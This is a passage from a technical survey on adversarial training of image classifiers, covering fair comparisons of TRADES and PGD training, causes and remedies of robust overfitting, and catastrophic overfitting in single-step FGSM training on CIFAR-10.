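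TRADES had a small lead when both methods used the same stopping rule and weight decay. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared the two on WRN-28-10 networks, and the table shows its results alongside the others. All figures are robust errors on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Test attack | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
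| As published in 2019 | 20-step PGD | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| Rice and colleagues, best checkpoints | PGD | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Rice and colleagues, end of training | PGD | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, early stopping | AutoAttack's PGD attacks and one other | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| Pang and colleagues, weight decay 0.0002 | AutoAttack | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| Pang and colleagues, weight decay 0.0005 | AutoAttack | 47.8% | 46.2% |

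The last three rows are the fairest comparisons because they use stronger attacks and equal settings. In them, TRADES leads by roughly one to two points, far less than the original 9.6. Even this lead may partly reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, since TRADES had the higher clean error in all three. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports that plain PGD training at a radius 20% larger than the test radius reduced robust error to 48.2%, level with TRADES, while keeping clean error slightly below that of TRADES.

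TRADES was still a strong method. It won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received 1,995 submissions and used a different dataset and distance measure. But the contest compared finished networks, so it could not separate the effect of the loss function from that of good training settings.

The problem affected many methods besides TRADES. Pang and colleagues listed the training settings for 21 versions of adversarial training, and only TRADES and Rice's version stopped training early. The schedules ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and the weight decays from 0.0001 to 0.0005. These settings also interact, because a network with a lower weight decay learns faster but starts to overfit sooner. Comparing methods after a fixed number of epochs can therefore mean measuring one at its best and another well after its best.

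The leaderboard figures for plain PGD training show how much such settings can matter. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's network has a robust error of 56.0%, and a network released by Rice's group has 46.6%. The second network is about twice as wide and was trained with early stopping and a higher weight decay, but the loss function is the same. Many papers that introduced a new loss function claimed smaller gains than this.

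### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Rice and colleagues had chosen their best checkpoints using the test images, which can make a result look better than it is, because the lowest of 200 test errors is likely to be partly luck. They therefore held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

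In this experiment, choosing the checkpoint on the test set lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points. A thousand images measure an error near 47% only to within about 1.6 points, but that is precise enough to detect a rise of several points, and every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last one distorts results much more, by about eight points on CIFAR-10. The 0.2-point figure comes from a single network, though, and even a small bias matters when two methods differ by only one point.

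The attack used to choose the checkpoint also has to be strong. *Uncovering the Limits* describes a network trained with MART, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images. Its robust error was 28.9% under 20-step PGD but 39.4% under stronger attacks. Choosing checkpoints with the weaker attack could end up selecting for gradient masking.

### What recent papers report

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that robust overfitting still occurs under standard PGD training, with robust test accuracy peaking partway through and then falling. They also studied distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities on attacked images. Learning from the first network's best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the second network, while learning from its last checkpoint made it worse.

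Papers now usually say which checkpoint they tested, but they don't all follow the same rule. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) labels its results "best" (the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD) or "final". *ExGrad* (2026) uses the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy for every method, including TRADES. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. Using one rule for all methods removes the unfairness in the original TRADES comparison. Reporting both the best and final checkpoints also lets readers see how much a method depends on stopping at the right time.

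## Why do adversarially trained networks overfit, and what prevents it?

Researchers disagree about why robust accuracy on test images drops late in adversarial training. Some attribute the drop to the number of training images or their labels, others to the images the network learns last, and others to the kind of solution it converges to. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

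### Too few images

Learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of d numbers scattered around the centre of its class:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

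The classes are centred at θ* and −θ*, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The entries of θ* have a typical size of 1, and σ may be as large as a small constant times the fourth root of d. The learner has to estimate θ*.

A single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. If an attacker may change each number by ε, the learner needs many more examples:

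$$n\le c_1\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{robust error}\approx\tfrac12,\qquad n\ge c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\ \Rightarrow\ \text{robust error}\le 1\%$$

Here n is the number of examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method, including neural networks. For a fixed ε, the gap between ordinary and robust learning therefore grows roughly as √d.

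For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every entry of θ* equal to 1 or −1. To classify a new example, the learner multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. With weights taken from one training example, the sum averages 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it rarely has the wrong sign. But those weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who moves every number by 0.25 against its weight lowers the sum by about 10,000, which cancels the signal. If the learner averages 100 (√d) training examples, most of the noise disappears and the average size of the weights shrinks to about 1. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 2,500.

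For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Photographs don't follow this model, so the theorem doesn't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. But experiments on real images show the same kind of gap. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

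The theory also helps explain why MNIST was so much easier. In a second artificial task, where every number in an example is 1 or −1, one training example is enough even for a robust classifier, as long as the classifier thresholds its input. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a fixed thresholding layer likewise reduced the number of MNIST images needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

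A shortage of training images explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but not why robust test accuracy peaks and then falls, because the network trains on the same 50,000 images throughout.

### Labels that no longer fit

In adversarial training, an attacked image keeps the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that this makes some labels wrong. If an attack makes a picture of a cat ambiguous enough that the correct label would be 90% cat and 10% other animals, the network is still trained to predict 100% cat. Over many such images, the effect is the same as mislabelling a tenth of them, and a large network trained for long enough will fit the wrong labels too.

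Dong and colleagues derived a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

where q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, and L, σ_m and σ_M describe how quickly the true probabilities change around an image. For small radii the bound grows with ε, and it shrinks as the clean images become less ambiguous. Robust overfitting followed the same pattern, fading at small radii and on a subset of images that several networks classified with high confidence.

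In their most informative experiment, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. It overfitted clearly at an attack radius of 16/255. Networks trained on the clean images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, did not. So an attack can cause overfitting without adapting to the network during training, but altering the images is not enough by itself.

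Wrong labels can also explain why clean accuracy hardly suffers. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes networks trained on data with some random labels. As the share of random labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, and much faster than clean test error.

In ordinary training, label noise can cause double descent, in which test error falls a second time as training continues. Dong and colleagues looked for this pattern in adversarial training by training a WRN-28-5 against PGD at a constant learning rate for far longer than the usual 200 epochs. Its robust error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and this second fall as separate phenomena, but their runs were too short to show the later drop.

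The main weakness of this account is that nobody knows the true label probabilities for an attacked photograph. Dong and colleagues estimated them from the outputs of an adversarially trained network, the kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to explain. The usual attack radius is also meant to be too small to change the true label, so most of the label noise would have to come from ambiguity.

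### Images that are too easy or too hard

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, sorted attacked training images by their loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label confidently. Robust accuracy still fell when they removed images with a large loss at epoch 100, just before overfitting usually begins, but not when they removed small-loss images throughout training. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Yu and colleagues think that the network becomes too robust for the attack on these images, and that training on such weak attacks is harmful.

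Removing an image as soon as its loss is small also stops the network from fitting it more closely. That would probably prevent overfitting regardless of why a close fit is harmful, so the experiment does little to distinguish between possible causes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, blame the hard images instead. They ranked the training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, removed 10,000 from one end of the ranking or the other, and tested WRN-28-10 networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, a more recent attack in the style of AutoAttack:

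| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the training images made the network more robust, but only if they were the hardest ones. Removing more than a fifth lowered robust accuracy again.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a network can fit hard images under attack only by memorising them. When the 5,000 hardest images were part of the training set, robust accuracy on them rose to as much as 100%. When they were not, it was 0%. Part of this contrast is built in, because these are images that networks tend to get wrong. A cleaner test used only 10,000 images for training:

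| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but they were useless for adversarial training, which produced a network that did worse than guessing. Hard images apparently contain patterns that help to classify new photographs, but few that still help under attack. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust test accuracy stayed about the same, so even the labels of these images contributed little to robustness.

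The timing also fits. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed.

Yu's small-loss images and Lee's hard images are probably often the same images at different stages of training. A hard image has a large loss until the network memorises it, and a small one afterwards. This would explain why Yu and colleagues traced most of the harm to images that became easy late, and why Lee's network lost robustness without the images that had been easy all along. Comparing the two sets image by image would show whether this is true.

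### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns how sensitive the trained network is to small changes in its own weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, moved the weights w a distance α in a random direction v and measured the average loss ρ on attacked training images:

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha v)$$

A slow rise in g means the network sits in a flat region of the loss, while a steep rise means the low loss depends on precise weights, which suggests that the network has fitted details of individual training images. Wu and colleagues generated new adversarial examples with PGD for each shifted network, because the old ones would have understated the loss.

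Their ResNet-18 was most robust at epoch 103. The region around its weights was flat until then and became steadily sharper afterwards. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same link with measures that ignore the scale of the weights. Ignoring scale matters because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 often leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but can make the same minimum look sharper or flatter.

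Sharpness may be a symptom of memorisation rather than a cause of lower robustness. Flatness also isn't enough to make a network robust. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest region but not the highest robust accuracy. Training with large random changes to the weights also produced a flat region, but made the network less robust because it could no longer fit the training images well.

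### Features shared between classes

Automobiles and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps a network rule out cats and frogs but also raises the score for "truck" when the image shows an automobile. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that a network uses such shared features while its loss is large, then drops them late in training because they keep the loss from falling further. The network then relies on features that belong to only one class, and has less other evidence to use when an attack disturbs them.

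To measure this, Wei and colleagues took the features in the network's last hidden layer and worked out how much each one adds to the score for a class, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They then compared the classes in pairs and added up the positive similarities. With ten classes, the total can range from 0 to 90. The table gives this total, followed by robust accuracy:

| Checkpoint | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
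|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7; 36.9% | 15.6; 29.8% | 14.4; 23.8% |
| Best | 25.6; 47.8% | 18.9; 38.7% | 17.5; 31.3% |
| Last | 9.0; 42.5% | 8.7; 34.1% | 8.4; 28.1% |

The use of shared features rises and falls with robust accuracy at all three radii. The two also fell together on CIFAR-100, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer, which is not convolutional. For a simple linear model with three classes, Wei and colleagues proved that adversarial training gives shared features no weight once the radius passes a threshold, even though giving them some weight would always improve robust accuracy.

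But the table also contains evidence against a simple causal link. At 8/255, the last checkpoint used shared features much less than the network did at epoch 10, yet was 5.6 points more robust. A network that memorises its training images may push its classes apart as a side effect, which would lower the total without causing the loss of robustness.

### The effect of the radius

Robust overfitting is mild at a radius of 2/255 and severe at 8/255, as most of these accounts predict. A stronger attack makes images more ambiguous, increases the number of hard images and makes the network more likely to drop shared features. In Lee's experiments, removing the hardest tenth of the images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 points at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255.

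Above 8/255 the fall becomes smaller again, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255 in Wei's table. Wei and colleagues attribute this to networks trained at a large radius learning fewer shared features, so they have fewer to lose. A simpler explanation is that these networks have less robustness to lose. The fall is 10% to 12% of the best accuracy at all three radii.

### Perturbing the weights

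Wu and colleagues turned their finding about flat regions into a training method, adversarial weight perturbation. It attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and v_l and w_l are the parts of v and w for layer l. The limit γ is usually 0.005, so each layer's weights change by at most half a percent of their size.

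Each training step begins with an ordinary ten-step PGD attack on a batch of images. One gradient step then perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch. The method calculates the training update at these perturbed weights, applies it and removes the perturbation. The weight perturbation adds about 8% to the training time.

Weight perturbation with γ = 0.01 raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at the last checkpoint from 44.44% to 54.73% under 20-step PGD. With γ = 0.005, it raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 52.79% to 55.39%, so the method does more than early stopping. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 27.22% at the best checkpoint to 20.82% at the last with plain adversarial training, but only from 30.71% to 30.28% with weight perturbation. Gains were smaller under AutoAttack, at 1.4 points for the best checkpoint of a WRN-34-10 with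 plain PGD training and 3.1 points with TRADES.

Yu and colleagues adapted the method to their own explanation by choosing the weight change that most raises the loss of images already below 1.5. They also tried a cruder approach, loss scaling, which multiplies every loss below 1.5 until it reaches that value. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-18 networks, along with results for softened labels from Dong and colleagues:

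| Training method | Tested by | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | Yu and colleagues | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | Yu and colleagues | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation for small-loss images | Yu and colleagues | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| Plain PGD training | Dong and colleagues | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Distillation, standard settings | Dong and colleagues | 48.76% | 46.33% |
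| Distillation, tuned settings | Dong and colleagues | 49.05% | 48.80% |

Loss scaling had looked very successful under 20-step PGD, with robust accuracy of 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last, but AutoAttack halved these figures. A small difference between the best and last checkpoints therefore does not show how robust a network is, and testing such a remedy only with PGD may measure a weakness of the attack.

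### Softer labels

If wrong labels cause overfitting, better labels should reduce it. Distillation can supply them by training a second network on a blend of the first network's probabilities and the original labels. Dong and colleagues chose the temperature and blend that best predicted the labels of held-out attacked images. They used a temperature of 1.47, which makes the probabilities somewhat more even, and gave those probabilities 80% of the weight in the blend. With these settings, the fall between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 5.9 points to 0.25.

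Lee and colleagues soften labels according to difficulty. They leave the easiest image's label unchanged and move the largest share of probability to the other classes for the hardest image. A WRN-28-10 trained this way reached 54.03% under Adaptive Auto Attack, compared with 51.80% for plain training. Spreading the same total amount of softening evenly over all images gave only 51.99%, so the benefit depends heavily on which labels are softened.

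### Averaging weights and adding data

In stochastic weight averaging, researchers average a network's weights over many points late in training and test the averaged network. In Lee's experiments, adding it to difficulty-based softening raised robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.91%. Distillation combined with averaging reached 53.49%. Lee and colleagues give one accuracy per method, so these figures show that averaging helps but not how much of the late drop in robust accuracy it prevents.

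Weight averaging may also make other remedies work better. Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup, which alter the training images, were no better than early stopping. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reported that such alterations can raise robust accuracy substantially when combined with weight averaging.

The most direct remedy for a shortage of training images is to add more. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, only extra photographs clearly beat early stopping, although robust accuracy still ended below its peak. Synthetic images from a generative model serve the same purpose and later raised the top CIFAR-10 scores.

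The benefits of these remedies overlap. Weight perturbation added 1.4 to 3.1 points to networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 0.5 to a network already trained with the extra photographs. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that combining Yu's weight perturbation with temporal ensembling, which softens labels using the network's own earlier predictions, was no better than weight perturbation alone. After 200 epochs of training with weight perturbation, the network assigned an average probability of only about 0.4 to the correct class of a training image. Both methods probably work largely by keeping the network from becoming too confident about its training images.

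### Can a network fit everything and stay robust?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that infinitely many networks have almost no adversarial training error and still have good robust accuracy on new data. Such a network needs only slightly more parameters than there are training images if the boundary between classes is smooth enough. The proof requires that images of different classes lie far apart, that labels are nearly unambiguous and that the attack radius is small. CIFAR-10 seems to meet the first of these conditions, because images from different classes differ by at least 0.42 in some pixel value, and attacks of radius 8/255 on both images would close only a small part of that gap.

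This proves that such networks exist, but not that training will find one. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied the result of training in a simpler model that approximates very wide networks. For very small attacks, they showed cases where adversarial training had a larger error on new data than ordinary training without regularisation, but a smaller error with the right amount of it. This agrees with the benefit of early stopping, though their model predicts numbers, not classes.

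Another proposal changes the goal of the attack used in training. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy loss can produce an image that the network still classifies correctly. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each, so the prediction is right and the loss is 1.08. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Maximising the loss selects the first perturbation, although only the second causes a misclassification.

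*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the network have different goals. In its method, BETA, the attacker targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the perturbation that puts a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one. The network still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images. Robey and his co-workers claim that this removes robust overfitting and gives about the same robustness as standard adversarial training. If that holds beyond their CIFAR-10 tests, it would count against explanations based on labels and hard images, because BETA changes neither. BETA also requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong class, and far more on datasets with more classes.

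### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. With too few images, a network runs out of patterns that survive an attack and starts to memorise the hardest images, whose labels the attack has made least reliable. Once it has memorised them, their loss is small, its weights are finely tuned, and the features it uses tend to be specific to one class. On this reading, Yu et al., Wu et al. and Wei et al. measured different effects of the same change.

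The explanations differ on what would happen with unlimited data. If the harm comes from memorising images or fitting their wrong labels, it should disappear when the network never sees the same image twice. But Wei's proof concerns the average loss over all possible images, so the pressure to drop shared features would remain with any amount of data. Researchers could test this by using a generative model to supply new images at every training step and checking whether robust accuracy stays at its peak or falls as before.

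It would take a different experiment to tell whether wrong labels or hard images cause robust overfitting. Researchers could ask people how likely each class seems for attacked versions of the hardest training images, then train on those answers. If wrong labels are the cause, robust overfitting should shrink. If these images lack patterns that survive an attack, the network would still have to memorise them, and more accurate labels would help no more than labels softened by the same amount at random.

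## Why can fast adversarial training lose its robustness suddenly?

Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack needs eleven gradient computations per batch. Training against the single-step FGSM attack needs only two, so it should take less than a fifth of the time. But models trained this way had failed against PGD in Mądry and colleagues' tests, and most researchers dismissed the method.

### A single step that seemed to be enough

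*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived FGSM training with a small change to the attack, which starts at a random point in the ball instead of at the original image. It then takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result to the permitted range. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way for 12 minutes had 46.06% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Mądry's network had scored 45.80% under a weaker attack, after more than 80 hours of training on the same hardware.

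Most of this speed-up came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues used alongside FGSM: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which greatly reduces the number of epochs needed. With these techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes and FGSM training in about 6, so using a single step made training less than three times faster. When PGD training ran for 69 minutes, it reached 50.69%, higher than any of the FGSM networks.

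FGSM training was also fragile, as four of their CIFAR-10 runs show:

| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two failed networks had been fairly robust earlier in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped those runs before the failure, their accuracy under PGD attack was 38.86% and 40.38%, although clean accuracy was only about 71%. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting.

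### What happens during the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it suddenly lost its robustness. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack than the one used in training, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Catastrophic overfitting destroys nearly all robustness to PGD within about an epoch, even on the training images. Robust overfitting usually lowers robust accuracy by several points over many epochs, and only on new images. Preventing one does not prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion protected networks from catastrophic overfitting, but the networks still became slightly less robust when they trained for longer than 30 epochs.

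Robustness can collapse in much less than an epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In a similar run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

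### Why one step stops working

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, with about the same gradient everywhere in the ball, and it can fail badly if the loss curves. Suppose the loss along the FGSM step is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 2.2 halfway to the edge of the ball, and falls back to 0.2 at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge and misses the peak, which PGD finds by taking small steps. A network with this loss surface does well in FGSM training without being robust, and training does not correct it because FGSM never produces an image near the peak.

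Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\ \eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is random noise, with each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the original and noisy images point in the same direction, and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as good an attack as PGD's many small ones.

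Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can suddenly lose its robustness, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they trained one at a radius of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so the origin of the curvature there is less clear.

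Plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the ball, and Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by giving the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not necessary.

One explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, since the noise and the step partly cancel. At a radius of 8/255, the perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. In networks stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255, it reached 36.35%.

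A shorter step only raises the perturbation radius at which robustness collapses. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start network had 0% robust accuracy. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii.

### Remedies at several radii

The most direct remedy is to keep the loss close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone because it requires differentiating a gradient. In You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025), training a ResNet-18 with GradAlign took 3.02 hours and reached 45.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fast training is meant to take less time than ten-step PGD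 training, which took 2.34 hours and reached 48.33%.

N-FGSM, a noise-based method from 2022, took only 0.58 hours in the same tests and reached 45.17%. It adds strong random noise to the image, often up to twice the radius, then takes an FGSM step and does not clip the result back into the ball. At a radius of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24/255. If the noise and the step are unrelated, the typical change is about 12/255, which is larger than in plain FGSM. N-FGSM avoids collapse even though its perturbations are longer, which suggests that length does not fully explain why random starts help.

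Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, changed the shape of the step instead. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value equally far, however small its gradient. In their method, ℓp-FGSM, the change to pixel value i is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where g is the gradient and ‖g‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of |g_i|^q. For very large p this is FGSM, and for p = 2 the step follows the gradient itself. In between, values with small gradients move less. The step is also shorter than in FGSM. With p = 32 and equal gradients everywhere, each value in a CIFAR-10 image would move by only 0.78ε.

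Their method chooses p separately for each image. It lowers p when a few pixel values account for most of the gradient, because the FGSM step then points furthest away from the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradients became concentrated in this way as a collapse began. They compared the method with others on WRN-28-10 networks, training and testing each at the same radius. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

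| Radius | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.91% | 81.42% | 81.32% | 80.84% |
| 6/255 | 57.24% | 58.26% | 59.14% | 59.24% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 49.51% | 50.12% | 51.31% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 42.39% | 41.42% | 45.87% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 36.82% | 35.16% | 41.09% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 25.11% | 26.24% | 37.16% |

All four methods are within two points of each other at 6/255, so a comparison at that value alone would not have shown that one of them has no robustness at 10/255.

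The large lead of ℓp-FGSM at 16/255 depends partly on the attack. It is 12 points ahead of N-FGSM under PGD but only 3.4 points ahead under AutoAttack, at 25.89% and 22.50%. It also depends on the training settings. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, the same training schedule and no extra data. Mehouachi and Jabari ran ℓp-FGSM under these rules, at 8/255 with a ResNet-18:

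| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| ℓp-FGSM | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 3.52 |

Here N-FGSM is one point ahead of ℓp-FGSM and slightly faster. With the setting chosen for CIFAR-10, ℓp-FGSM alone also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100. The evidence that ℓp-FGSM makes collapse less likely is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces more robust networks.

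### Collapse as weight drift

Pan looked for the cause in the network's weights rather than in the attack. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights that gives recent values more influence. When the current weights of the FGSM-trained network lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

Pan then moved the weights in small steps from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Pan concluded that the weights drift, and that training neither causes nor counteracts the change.

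That conclusion may be too strong. Accuracy against FGSM doubled in the collapse Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, which suggests that the training loss can improve noticeably. Pan also trained on heavily softened labels, for which even perfect predictions have a loss of at least 1.4, while guessing equally among ten classes gives 2.3. If the measured loss included this softening, a change of 7.5% is a sizeable part of the possible range.

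The proposed remedy replaces the current weights with the averaged ones whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD, measured on 1,000 held-out images, falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Over four CIFAR-10 runs, ResNet-18 networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. This matched multi-step PGD training with weight averaging and took roughly half the time. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

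Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two reached about 50.7%. When Pan trained with the reset, only one of the four runs needed it, but in that run it clearly helped. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later and the network ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset would have missed one of the two collapses in the runs without it, because accuracy on the held-out images stayed near 59% under ten-step PGD. Pan also calculated that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53% even if four runs show no collapse.

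### How tests miss a collapse

Testing a collapsed network with FGSM, the attack used in training, can make it look more robust, because accuracy under FGSM tends to rise. PGD with only a few steps may also miss the collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. This is gradient masking, made worse by a step size of 2/255, which lets three steps cover only 6/255 of the permitted 8/255. Even under 50-step PGD, the two collapsed networks kept about 25% accuracy, more than three times their accuracy under AutoAttack.

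Choosing the best checkpoint can also hide a collapse. The 37.28% for plain FGSM in the *FastAT Benchmark* comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so the method looks weak but stable even though its training runs collapse. In a control experiment by Mehouachi and Jabari, FGSM with added noise and an extra penalty collapsed at epoch 37 in one of three runs. That run's best checkpoint before the collapse scored 39.21% under AutoAttack, while the other two runs averaged 49.34%.

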